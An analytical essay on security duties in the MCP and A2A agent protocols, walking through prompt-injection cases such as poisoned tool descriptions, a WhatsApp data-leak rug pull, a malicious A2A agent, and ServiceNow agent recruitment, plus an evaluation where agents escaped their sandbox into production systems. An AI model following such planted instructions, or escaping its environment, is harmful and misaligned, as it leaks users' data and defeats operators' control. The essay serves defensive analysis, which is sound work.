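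The client now starts every exchange and can end one by not repeating its request, and servers MUST NOT assume that the client will repeat it. This gives the client more control than a design in which a server could open the conversation, but the content of the server's requests has barely changed. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for the official Python SDK, the old request types survive inside the server's replies and reach the same functions in the client. A server can still choose what to ask, and it may ask again each time the client retries. Text in these replies can mislead a user or a model just as text in the server's requests could before July.

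The July revision gave servers more discretion in one respect. It moved long-running work into an optional extension called Tasks. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) notes that a server may now answer a call with a task handle even if the client did not ask for one in that request. The client has to declare that it supports the extension, but the server decides which calls become tasks.

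### Is the server subordinate to the host?

The architecture gives Lotfi and colleagues good reason to call MCP servers subordinate. According to Model Context Protocol, the host controls which servers it connects to and how long each connection lasts, and it enforces consent. Since July, servers have not been able to send requests.

The client depends on the server's honesty. The server writes the descriptions from which the model chooses tools, and supplies the annotations that a host may use to decide whether to prompt the user. It also names the scopes the client should request. It can mark certain inputs to be copied into message headers, where network equipment along the route can read them. Server developers SHOULD NOT mark passwords or personal data for copying. The client MUST reject incorrectly formatted markings, but a correctly formatted marking on a sensitive field passes that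 check.

The host controls whether a call takes place, but the server controls what the call does and most of what the host knows about it. For example, a user might approve a tool labelled as read-only that then deletes a record on the server. The host asked for consent and every message was valid, but the user did not agree to the deletion.

A false label matters less if the server runs on the user's computer and the operating system denies it access to the network or to most files. A remote server runs on a machine that its operator controls, and the host receives only the replies. Calling a remote server "subordinate" therefore describes the order of messages and gives little information about trust. The host can still limit the damage by withholding data and permissions, but the specification mostly recommends these measures rather than requiring them.

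### An A2A task from discovery to completion

The A2A specification doesn't describe either agent as subordinate. Most of its firm requirements concern how the remote agent admits callers.

**Discovery.** The supplier's agent MUST make an agent card available, commonly at a standard address on the supplier's website. It MAY sign the card, which lets the purchasing agent detect any changes made since the holder of a particular key signed it. Clients SHOULD verify a signature before they trust a card. The purchasing company still has to decide whose keys to accept and how to handle unsigned cards. An unsigned card fetched over an encrypted connection at least comes from whoever controls that web address, but neither the connection nor a signature is evidence that the supplier can deliver pumps.

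**Authentication.** In production, both sides MUST use an encrypted connection, and the client SHOULD check the server's certificate. The supplier's agent lists the credential types it accepts on its card. The purchasing agent obtains a credential outside A2A, perhaps when the company opens an account with the supplier, and sends it with every request. The supplier's agent MUST authenticate every request as its card requires. A2A lets the parties choose the type of credential, so their choice determines whether a token works at only one recipient, as MCP's audience rule requires.

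A2A version 1.0 requires servers to check authorization on every operation and to limit results to what the caller may see. If a purchasing agent asks for a list of tasks, the list must not include a rival's orders, and a rival that learns a task's ID must not be able to open the task with the ID alone. MCP's guidance only recommends this kind of per-caller check for handles.

However, the supplier decides where the boundaries lie, so it sets the policy on freight bookings that Gallo's test depends on. Because execution is hidden, the supplier's agent also does not have to disclose that it has called the carrier. The purchasing agent sees that the task is in progress, as it would if the supplier's agent were reading its own price list.

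Long tasks can also expose the remote agent to the caller. A caller that doesn't want to keep a connection open can supply a web address for updates, if the remote agent supports this. The remote agent then sends messages to an address chosen by an outsider, which may be inside the agent's own network where the outsider could not reach it. The address is like the file name that Hardy's customer gave to the compiler. The A2A Project advises servers not to trust such addresses blindly, and the operator has to work out which ones to refuse.

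A called agent can pause a task when it needs something from the caller. Suppose the supplier's agent needs to know whether the company's loading bay can take a large truck. It marks the task as needing input and asks, and the purchasing agent answers with another message in the same task. If the supplier's agent needs a further credential, such as one for the company's account with the carrier, it marks the task as needing authorization. The A2A specification recommends that the agent receive the credential through a secure channel outside the conversation. If the caller is itself working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until someone can grant it.

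MCP is stricter than A2A about requests for information. It forbids servers to ask for secrets through a form and specifies what the user must see. A2A has no host between the agents and a person, and it does not prescribe a consent screen, so the purchasing agent's developer has to decide which questions the agent may answer by itself. Questions arrive as ordinary text in a task that is waiting for input, whether they are about the loading bay, which is harmless to discuss, or the company's budget, which would give the supplier an advantage in the negotiation.

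The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and the quote arrives as an artifact. "Completed" is the remote agent's own assessment. The protocol provides no independent test of the work, so the purchasing agent has to judge whether the price is plausible and whether the text is safe to give its model. The A2A Project's sample code comes with a warning that developers should treat everything an outside agent sends as untrusted input, including its card, messages, artifacts and status reports. This is good advice, and it covers the risk to the caller from incoming content more fully than the protocol's mandatory steps do.

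A2A therefore sets firm requirements for how the called agent controls access, but mostly leaves the caller to judge the called agent for itself. Conforming to A2A also doesn't guarantee security, since Lotfi and colleagues found flaws in the protocol itself through formal analysis.

### Duties by side and strength

The table lists the main duties. "Lower-case must" marks wording that lacks the formal force of a capitalised MUST. Conditions in brackets mark duties that apply only to software that uses an optional feature.

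| Protocol | Side | Duty | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Caller | Treat tool annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | MUST |
| MCP | Caller | Name the target server when requesting a token (with authorization) | MUST |
| MCP | Caller | Compare the issuer named in an authorization response with the expected one (with authorization) | MUST |
| MCP | Caller | Show which server is asking for information, and let the user decline (with elicitation) | MUST |
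| MCP | Caller | Obtain explicit consent before invoking a tool or exposing user data | Lower-case must |
| MCP | Caller | Keep a person able to refuse tool calls, and show inputs before sending them | SHOULD |
| MCP | Caller | Validate results before the model reads them | SHOULD |
| MCP | Callee | Validate inputs, control access, limit call rates and sanitise outputs | MUST |
| MCP | Callee | Accept only tokens issued for it, and never pass them on (with authorization) | MUST |
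| MCP | Callee | Treat its own notes as hostile input when the client returns them | MUST |
| MCP | Callee | Keep requests for secrets out of forms in the client (with elicitation) | MUST |
| MCP | Both | Support authorization | OPTIONAL |
| A2A | Both | Encrypt connections in production | MUST |
| A2A | Caller | Check the server's certificate | SHOULD |
| A2A | Caller | Verify a signature before trusting an agent card | SHOULD |
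| A2A | Caller | Judge whether an artifact is correct and safe to use | Left to implementers |
| A2A | Callee | Make an agent card available | MUST |
| A2A | Callee | Sign the agent card | MAY |
| A2A | Callee | Authenticate every request | MUST |
| A2A | Callee | Check authorization on every operation | MUST |
| A2A | Callee | Decide what each caller may see and set in motion | Left to implementers |
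| A2A | Callee | Receive additional credentials outside the conversation | SHOULD |

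## The view that the calling agent must protect itself

MCP and A2A leave most of the work of protecting a calling agent to its developers. Some people who work on MCP defend this, arguing that a rule for servers restrains only operators who intend to follow it, so a caller needs defences that work whatever the server does.

The argument came up when MCP's designers first discussed annotations, the labels a server uses to declare, for example, that a tool only reads data. According to Model Context Protocol, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. The designers compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

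The caller also has information that the called agent lacks. A purchasing agent can use an inaccurate quote to make a rough estimate for next year's budget, but not to order two hundred pumps. The supplier's agent may receive the same request in both cases. Only the purchasing company knows what the quote is for, what its agent has permission to do next and what a mistake would cost.

The caller's risk also depends on its other connections. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated this with a hostile calendar entry, a server that read the calendar and a tool that ran code. According to Model Context Protocol (MCP), the risk belongs to the whole session, not to any single server. MCP is designed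 to stop servers from seeing into one another, so only the host can notice a dangerous combination, and even very strict duties on servers could not replace that check.

### How hostile text reaches the caller

A poisoned tool description contains instructions for the model that the user does not see. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents, describes a test with Cursor, a popular AI coding application. The researchers gave Cursor a tool for adding two numbers. Instructions in the tool's description led the agent to read a file of credentials and a private login key from the user's computer and send both to the tool's server as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input.

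Tool descriptions can influence the model before it calls any tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) therefore compares checks made when a tool is called to a security system that turns on only once intruders are inside. The comparison goes slightly too far, because a planted instruction still needs a later action to do harm, and the user may be asked to approve that action. But the request may be for a tool the user trusts.

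Invariant Labs' second test connected a trusted email server and a malicious server to the same agent. The malicious server's description contained false instructions about the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the malicious tool.

Honest servers can accidentally interfere with each other, for example when two of them offer a tool called "search". Model Context Protocol recommends that clients tell such tools apart, for instance by adding a server identifier to each tool's name. It advises against using the name a server gives itself as the identifier, because another server may use the same name.

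A server's operator can also win approval for a tool with a harmless description and replace the description later, which security researchers call a rug pull. MCP servers that support change notices SHOULD send one when their tools change, but only to clients that have subscribed, and a hostile operator has no reason to send one. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, where the client stores a fingerprint of the approved description and checks it before using the tool. Pinning would catch a changed description, but not a change in what a remote server's tool does if the description stays the same. MCP's list of open topics still includes whether a change after approval is a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event.

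A2A's agent cards carry similar risks. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that a card's descriptions, skills and examples can contain text that manipulates the calling agent. The remote agent's operator can also change the card after callers rely on it.

Even a failed call brings in outside text, because the server writes the tool's error messages and MCP clients SHOULD pass them to the model so that it can correct its request.

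### The WhatsApp demonstration

The WhatsApp demonstration in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with interference between servers. The agent sent the user's chat history to the attacker in an ordinary WhatsApp message. Isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the agent did everything with the trusted server's tools.

The user still had to approve the message, but the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the visible part of the message looked like a short greeting. The chat history was further along the same line, out of view unless the user scrolled sideways.

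In a second experiment, the researchers attacked without a malicious server by sending the target a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message, followed the instructions and leaked the user's contacts. This took more work because the researchers had to adapt the message to the data that would surround it. They suspect that models give tool output less authority than tool descriptions.

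Both attacks worked against a real application with a real messaging tool, but Invariant Labs built the set-ups itself and gives no success rate. The second experiment supports self-protection more strongly, because a caller that connected only to trustworthy servers would still have been vulnerable. The hostile text was in a stranger's message, which a trustworthy server passed on.

### A conversation with a malicious agent

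In 2025, Unit 42 examined what a malicious agent could do during a longer exchange over A2A. It built a financial assistant as the calling agent and a malicious research assistant as the called agent. A user asked to see an investment portfolio and then requested a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant delegated the briefing to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions before returning it. The financial assistant's answers revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation.

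In a second test, the research assistant inserted instructions that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares, although the user had asked only for news. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, perhaps from the first attack. Their developer interface displayed every step of the exchange, but a typical chatbot would have shown the user only the final answer.

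Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack outside its own tests. Those tests used one pair of purpose-built agents. They show that a called agent can abuse a long exchange, but they don't measure how well commercial agents would resist.

The team also argues that MCP does not allow this kind of attack, because MCP servers generally keep no history and do not use AI models. That contrast is weaker now that an MCP server can send the client questions over several rounds, and its developer can use a language model to write them.

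### The dispute over MCP's local transport

In April 2026 a public dispute began over programs that the caller starts on its own machine. MCP's local transport, called stdio, lets a host launch a server using a command in the host's settings. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs) run the command and then try to connect to the server. If the command doesn't start a server, the host gets an error, but the command has already run.

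OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design flaw. The behaviour is harmless when a developer writes the command but dangerous when an application lets outsiders influence it, for example through a web form or an AI assistant that can edit the settings. OX Security used prompt injection to make the assistant in Windsurf, a coding application, add an entry to its MCP settings file, and the new command ran without further action by the user.

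Anthropic declined to change the design. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected", and that the rest of its position is known only through OX. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post promoting its author's own security product, quotes the reply OX says it received from Anthropic in January, which called the design "a secure default".

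Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server can already execute any code once somebody has run it, so the SDK does not try to defend the host against it. Anyone who wants to run the server with fewer privileges has to enforce the isolation. According to the security firm Cantina, MCP's guidance does treat setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing (running the program where it can reach little else).

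Others side with Anthropic. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that the security company ARMO considers a local server no more dangerous than any software package a developer installs. LangChain, whose toolkit passes commands on in the same way, replied that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. According to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the shared argument is that a universal standard should be flexible and not restrict what developers can run.

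OX Security replies that this puts "the entire burden of security on the downstream developer", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*. OX's best evidence is Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Flowise's developers knew about the risk, so they permitted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got around these restrictions in one step by using a permitted command's option for running other commands.

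The Flowise case shows that a careful developer can still get this wrong. OX's proposal to put a list of allowed commands in the SDK could fail in the same way unless the list also restricted the commands' options. It would be better to let outsiders choose only from complete commands that the developer had written in advance. OX also suggests a flag that developers would have to set before their application could run arbitrary commands. The flag would warn developers and make risky code easy to find, though it would not stop an attack on an application whose developer had set it carelessly.

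Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, takes a position between the two. He told Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, that the problem looks more like applications failing to check their input than a fault in the protocol. He still considers it serious, partly because developers now have to fix it at thousands of integration points instead of in one revision. When OX Security published its list of ten affected products, it marked only three as patched.

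Anthropic's position is convincing when a user knowingly runs a server, but less so when a stranger supplies the command through a web form, because nobody on the caller's side chose to run that code. The application's developer made the mistake, but the SDK's maintainers could have made it harder to make. Both camps accept that protection belongs on the calling side, but they disagree about whether the SDK or the application built on it should provide it.

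The figures that OX published differ in how much they establish:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 6 live platforms | Researchers ran commands on them |
| 9 of 11 marketplaces | They accepted a harmless test submission |
| 915 LangFlow installations | Researchers found them on the public internet |
| 7,374 servers | Researchers found them with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines |
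| Up to 200,000 servers | Estimate |
| More than 150 million downloads | Total for several software packages |

The tests on live platforms and marketplaces are the strongest evidence. Letta AI, one of the six platforms, did not offer local servers in its interface but accepted one when the researchers altered a request. According to bdtechtalks, GitHub was the only marketplace to reject the submission, and Cline did not respond. The search results are weaker evidence because they show how many servers were reachable, not whether an attack on each would succeed.

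The download total is a poor measure of how many systems are at risk. flyingpenguin breaks it down into 73 million for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. The last two depend on MCP's code, so one installation may count twice. Patch Day Alert adds that automated systems inflate such counts by downloading the same package repeatedly. Many of the applications that use these packages may also never let an outsider reach the command.

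### Can users give meaningful consent?

MCP's main safeguard for the caller is a person who can refuse a tool call. In the Invariant Labs tests, that person could approve the harmful call without seeing what it would send. Showing users the full tool descriptions would help, but few people will read technical text for dozens of tools. Full descriptions would help less against obfuscated instructions, which Beretta, Carlock and Pease include in an overview of MCP exploits for the software company Elastic.

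Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* concerns Anthropic's MCP server for Slack, the workplace messaging service. It says that most AI systems now ask before they use a tool, but that many users probably switch to unsupervised use over time. It warns that data could leak even if a user lets an agent post unsupervised to only one private channel.

Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. Most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server turn on its read-only mode.

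Consent works better when requests are rare and concern an effect that the user can recognise. Unit 42 recommends pausing before any sensitive action and asking the user through a fixed part of the interface or a separate notification, so that the model cannot influence the question. A user who had asked for market news would probably refuse a request to buy ten shares, but might not notice that a phone number belonged to the wrong person. A purchasing agent that places hundreds of orders overnight can't wait for a person to approve each one, so its owner has to set limits in advance.

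### Can a caller check work it cannot see?

A caller can check parts of a reply. The purchasing agent can compare the supplier's price with rival quotes and confirm that the total matches the quantity, but it cannot confirm the delivery date until the pumps arrive. It also cannot learn from the reply what the supplier did with the company's data. In Unit 42's first test, the attacker would still have had the user's conversation even if the news briefing had been accurate.

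For long exchanges, Unit 42 proposes context grounding. The client records the purpose of the original request, compares each instruction from the remote agent with it, and ends the session if they diverge. This would probably flag an instruction to buy shares during a request for news. It would be less useful against a relevant question that asks for too much information, such as how much the company has budgeted for pumps. Unit 42 reports no tests of the method. If a language model makes the comparison, hostile text might mislead that model too.

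The caller can protect itself more dependably with defences that do not require it to judge the reply. It can withhold data that the task does not need and use ordinary software to restrict what the model may do after reading a reply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) likewise advises developers to use network controls or sandboxing wherever they need a guarantee. The cloud company Akamai warns that the July 2026 revision of MCP leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves.

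None of these defences protects the called agent. If the supplier's agent books a truck that nobody wants, the purchasing agent's checks can all pass, because the quote is accurate and the supplier pays for the freight.

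## The view that the called agent must check every request

In the pump example, only the supplier can stop its own agent from booking a truck nobody wants. The called agent holds the resource, so every request to use it passes through software that the agent's operator controls. A hostile or compromised caller will send a bad request that a careful one might withhold, and then only the called agent can refuse it before the harm is done.

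A2A's official guidance takes this view, requiring an agent that works with databases or other internal systems to enforce authorization before it performs a sensitive action. It calls such an agent "a gatekeeper". Because A2A leaves the rules to each operator, the software company Red Hat warns of authorization creep, in which permissions build up beyond what anyone intended.

A caller with a good reputation can still make an unacceptable request, just as a customer that has paid its bills for ten years can still ask for a rival's discount. An earlier approval doesn't make a later request acceptable either. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a server that uses authorization to verify every incoming request, including one that carries a handle from an earlier call.

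### One consent, two clients

The same guidance describes a case in which a called server benefits the wrong client. An MCP server acts as a proxy between many AI applications and an online file store. Each application registers with the proxy and gets its own ID, but the proxy uses a single fixed ID with the file store, so the file store cannot tell the applications apart.

A user connects an ordinary application to the file store through the proxy. The user approves the proxy's access on the file store's consent screen, and the file store sets a cookie in the user's browser recording the approval. Later, an attacker registers a different client with the proxy and gets the user to open a link that starts a new authorization. Because the browser still has the cookie and the request carries the same proxy ID, the file store skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends an authorization code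 to the address the attacker registered. The attacker can exchange that code for a token and use it to reach the user's files through the proxy.

This attack doesn't defeat any identity check. The user and the proxy are genuine, and the file store's record that the user agreed to the proxy is accurate. The user never agreed to the attacker's client, but the file store cannot account for that because it has no information about that client.

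The proxy has that information, so it should make the check that stops the attack. The proxy MUST keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the file store. The attacker's client is not on the list, so the proxy stops and shows its own consent page. The page has to name the client, list the permissions it requests and show the address that will receive the code. A user who opened the link by accident can then refuse.

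The Model Context Protocol also requires the proxy to confirm that the return address exactly matches the registered one. That would not stop this attack, because the attacker registered the address. The consent page can also fail, since a client can register under a familiar-sounding name.

The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated the automatic registration that this attack relies on, though proxies that still support it remain vulnerable. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that MCP now recommends that a client that is not already registered identify itself by a web address. The address is better evidence of who runs a client, but consent to one client would still not extend to another.

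### What a forwarded token hides

A called agent often needs another service to finish its work, and the easiest way to get access is to pass on the token it received. MCP forbids this for reasons beyond the risk of theft.

Suppose the purchasing company has a token for the carrier's delivery service. It gives the token to the supplier's MCP server, which accepts it without checking whom it was for and forwards it unchanged. The carrier finds that the token is valid and names the carrier as its audience, so it accepts the request. But the token contains no evidence about the server that sent it. The carrier may assume that the supplier's server vetted the request, when the server only relayed it.

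The carrier may also limit the supplier's requests or monitor its traffic for unusual patterns, but neither protection works here because these requests arrive under the customer's identity. Investigators using the carrier's logs will then look at the wrong party. If the supplier's server cannot read the token, it cannot tell its callers apart, and anyone with a stolen token can use the server to extract data. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can get into the others.

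When the supplier's server uses its own token, it has to decide whether to serve the customer, and the carrier separately decides whether to serve the supplier. Model Context Protocol also gives a practical reason to start with separate tokens. A server that only relays requests today may need its own controls later, and they are easier to add if the tokens are already separate.

### ServiceNow's discoverable agents

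ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to manage internal support requests and other work. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that someone with very few permissions could get ServiceNow's AI agents to perform actions reserved for administrators.

Three default settings let ServiceNow's agents find each other and share work. The available language models supported searching for other agents, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and the platform marked each newly published agent as discoverable.

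Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One read and categorised support tickets, while the other could read, create and update records. Costello also created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket containing planted instructions from that account. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out.

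ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that the company confirmed the design was deliberate. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because the behaviour was not a bug.

The reply is fair in that customers could have changed the settings, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the defaults, because AppOmni says agents often ended up on the same team without users realising it. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this behaviour, so it has a commercial interest. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists the finding as research into a risk, not an incident.

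The case is a problem for the view that the called agent should check every request, because the records agent could have checked the user's permissions and found nothing wrong. By default, these agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction. Here that was the administrator, who was allowed to read one ticket and update the other. Whoever planted the text was not, but checking the administrator's permissions would not have revealed that.

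AppOmni found another flaw in ServiceNow's platform that fits the view much better. An attacker needed only an employee's email address to act as that employee, according to TechInformed. The called side had failed to establish who was asking, a fault its developers can fix. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts, and CyberScoop reports that the company had no evidence of earlier attacks.

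### Permissions for each skill and task

ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) describes controls that can reduce an agent's authority even when an administrator invokes it. An access list determines who may invoke an agent. A role mask then limits which of that person's roles the agent can use. If a workflow calls an agent and both have masks, the agent's roles are

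user's roles ∩ workflow's mask ∩ agent's mask,

where ∩ keeps only the roles that appear in every set. A tool can narrow them further. Each access list also applies to the roles that remain, so an agent reserved for administrators will refuse a workflow whose mask has removed the administrator role, even if an administrator started it. Masks don't apply to an agent with a fixed identity of its own, which keeps all the roles of that identity.

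A mask would probably have prevented Costello's agents from making someone an administrator, because neither agent needs that power for its ordinary work. It would have been less useful against the copied ticket, because the records agent has to read and update records to do its job.

A2A supports permissions for individual skills, and an agent card can list what each skill requires, but enforcing these permissions is harder. An MCP request includes the name of the tool to be called, so ordinary software can check it against a list. AGNTCY points out that an A2A request has no field for the skill, so the called agent has to infer it from the message. Suppose the supplier gives quotes to anyone but books freight only for customers with an account. A request for a guaranteed delivery date could fall under either skill, so the supplier's agent has to interpret the message to determine which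 rule applies.

AGNTCY proposes that callers declare the skill, actions and resources they expect a request to involve. The declaration could narrow the caller's existing permissions but not expand them, because otherwise a caller could gain authority by claiming it. If the purchasing agent declared that it was requesting a quote, the supplier's agent would have to refuse or ask for authorization before booking a truck. This would solve the freight problem, but nobody has registered such an extension yet.

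Some software has only recently begun to make more basic checks. Agno, a framework for building agents, used to accept any A2A request from an authenticated caller. It now also checks whether the caller has the permissions each request needs.

Permissions can also depend on the task. An Internet-Draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, argues that businesses need permissions that vary with the type of task and the sensitivity of the data. AGNTCY's existing system is called task-based access control, but it applies the same permissions to every task a caller brings. Administrators list the tools that each calling service may use and mark those that need human approval. The system checks the list at every call, so an administrator can withdraw a permission without waiting for a token to expire.

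Limiting a permission to one task would require an agreed record of what someone approved and when the approval ends. A2A lets an agent pause a task to request authorization, but does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Its working draft does forbid agents from assuming that an approval extends to later messages in the same task. AGNTCY is still designing such a record.

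### When caller and callee must name each other

Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, describe Touba, a programming language in which both sides have to agree to a connection in advance. Agent a₁ may delegate to agent a₂ only if

a₂ ∈ Uses(a₁) and a₁ ∈ Callers(a₂).

Uses(a₁) is the set of tools and agents that a₁ may call, and Callers(a₂) is the set of agents that a₂ accepts requests from. The supplier's agent could book freight with the carrier's agent only if its developer had listed that agent in Uses and the carrier had listed the supplier's agent in Callers.

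ServiceNow's agents also had to meet two conditions, sharing a team and being discoverable, but the platform met both automatically. Mutual admission helps only if somebody chooses the entries deliberately. An administrator drawing up a list for the agent that categorised tickets would have had little reason to include one that could rewrite records, and without that entry Costello's attack would have failed. AppOmni similarly recommends small teams containing only the agents a particular job requires. ServiceNow's *Data Discovery util AI agent* describes third-party agents' access to one of the company's ready-made agents as off by default.

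Lo and colleagues proved that their rules hold whatever the language model produces, provided that the checks are correct and every action passes through them. They also explored a small model of the system in 4,608 configurations. When they removed the checks one at a time, their test detected all ten weakened versions. Strict admission did not seem to hinder ordinary work. In seven business cases, each run five times, Touba's main version completed all 35 runs with six of the seven language models and 30 with the other. The researchers found no clear difference between Touba and three widely used frameworks.

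Admission still gives a caller indirect access to everything the called agent offers it. Touba checks each action against the called agent's authority but does not limit that authority to what the caller could do itself. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised caller could exploit this with valid requests, making the called agent a confused deputy. They suggest narrower interfaces and limits on the values each caller may send. For instance, the carrier might let the supplier's agent book no more than five trucks a day.

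ServiceNow's masks reduce this risk because authority can only shrink from one step to the next. The same rule would block useful work between companies, such as arranging delivery through a carrier where the customer has no account.

Naming callers in advance is also impractical for an agent that serves the public. A supplier that wants new customers has to admit companies it knows little about, so it must protect itself mainly by limiting what new callers can do.

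### Permission and purpose

A called agent can check whether a request is allowed much more easily than whether it serves the purpose of the person behind it. Lo and colleagues distinguish an agent's mandate, which describes its task in ordinary language, from the conditions that software can enforce. An action can satisfy every condition without serving the mandate.

Suppose planted text in a rival's quote leads the purchasing agent to order two thousand pumps instead of two hundred. The supplier's agent receives an order from a real customer, with a valid token and within the customer's credit limit. The evidence of the problem is in the purchasing agent's context, which A2A is designed to keep hidden. Red Hat notes that A2A has no specific control against prompt injection that spreads between agents, and recommends general measures such as authentication and minimal permissions. These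 would limit the damage but would not alert the supplier that planted text had influenced the order.

A caller can also misbehave without an attacker. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI evaluation in which agents had a legitimate objective, to solve a security benchmark. They escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for anything that would help them finish.

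The called agent's operator can require a person to review unusual or powerful actions. AppOmni recommends this for tools that change records or send email, and says attacks like Costello's succeed only when tools run without supervision. A supplier could phone the customer's purchasing manager before accepting an order ten times the usual size. It could not phone about every order, though, and an order for two hundred unwanted pumps would look normal.

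Who reviews an action also matters. AGNTCY argues that a person approving an action needs to know both the original objective and the specific action requested, because neither is enough on its own. The supplier's staff can see the order, but only the customer knows what it asked its agent to buy.

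## The view that protocols must carry proof of who asked

Some engineers want agent protocols to include in every request a record of who first asked for the work and which agents passed it on. The supplier could verify this record, which would give it part of the information it lacks.

One argument for this view is that a supplier can end up paying for a truck nobody needs even when every agent in the chain is honest, careful and follows its own rules. The carrier's agent cannot tell whether there is a customer behind the freight booking, and the purchasing agent cannot tell whether any carrier agreed to the delivery date. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces this to secure connections, which authenticate only the two programs at their ends, so the original caller is invisible beyond the first hop.

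If the supplier's agent drops the customer's identity when it makes the booking, the carrier cannot recover it, however strict its own checks are. Lotfi and colleagues therefore argue that the protocol should define the record of who asked, because that record works only if every participant preserves it.

An agent's identity can also be lost inside a single company. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF's working group on workload identity (the identity of running programs), Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of their orchestrator, the agent that divides a job among them. Every request then looks as if the orchestrator sent it.

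### An attacker who breaks no rules

The most detailed evidence for this view is A2ABreak, Lotfi and colleagues' analysis of A2A version 1.0, published in September 2026. A2ABreak assumes an attacker that authenticates properly, sends only messages the protocol permits, obeys every MUST and SHOULD, and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed agent cards. Any attack that is still possible therefore comes from a gap in the specification rather than a programmer's mistake.

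To find such gaps, the researchers turned the specification into a state model, which maps the conditions an exchange can be in, such as a task waiting for input, and the permitted transitions between them. Language models extracted 929 statements from the specification, 283 of which described states or transitions. Removing duplicates left 37 states and 76 transitions. People checked the results between stages.

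A language model then searched the map for paths that would violate one of the specification's security goals. A path counted as a flaw only if a compliant party could follow it and no rule of any strength prevented it. The map seems to have mattered, since Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks in two runs when given only the specification, and all nine failed the same checks, mostly because existing rules already blocked them.

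Five runs with the map produced 17 candidates, and the automated check rejected one. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the remaining 16. They confirmed 11, identified one duplicate and threw out four because existing rules prevented the attack.

| Stage of the task | Confirmed flaw | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nobody verifies the skills on an agent card | Data goes to an agent that cannot do the work |
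| Discovery | The rules on signatures leave a gap in deciding which keys to trust | A caller accepts an impostor's card |
| Start | A shared conversation has no owner | One client reads or distorts another's conversation |
| Execution | Live updates can continue after a client loses access | Data leaks |
| Execution | An artifact sent in pieces lacks an integrity check | The result changes on the way |
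| Execution | A task can change between a check and the action that relies on it | A client exceeds its permissions |
| Execution | The agent can send updates to an unverified web address | Data leaks or a service overloads |
| Pause | A request for authorization can widen permissions | An agent gains too much access |
| Pause | The original principal's identity disappears between hops | An intermediary collects credentials |
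| Pause | Agents can wait for one another in a circle | Work stops |
| Pause | A paused task has no time limit | Work stops |

Counting all eleven flaws as support for carrying proof of who asked overstates the case. The loss of identity between hops is direct evidence that protocols need this proof. But a paused task needs a time limit no matter how well the protocol records its origin, and several of the other flaws also need ordinary repairs.

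### Did the tool find everything?

Lotfi and colleagues report a precision of 73.3% and an F1 score of 84.6%. Precision is the share of reported flaws that were real, which is 11 out of 15 without the duplicate. Recall is the share of all real flaws that the tool found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An F1 score of 84.6% with a precision of 73.3% implies a recall of 100%. The reviewers looked only at candidates that A2ABreak had proposed, so their review could not reveal any flaws it had missed. The perfect recall therefore follows from this way of counting and doesn't show that A2ABreak found every flaw, and the F1 score adds no information to the precision.

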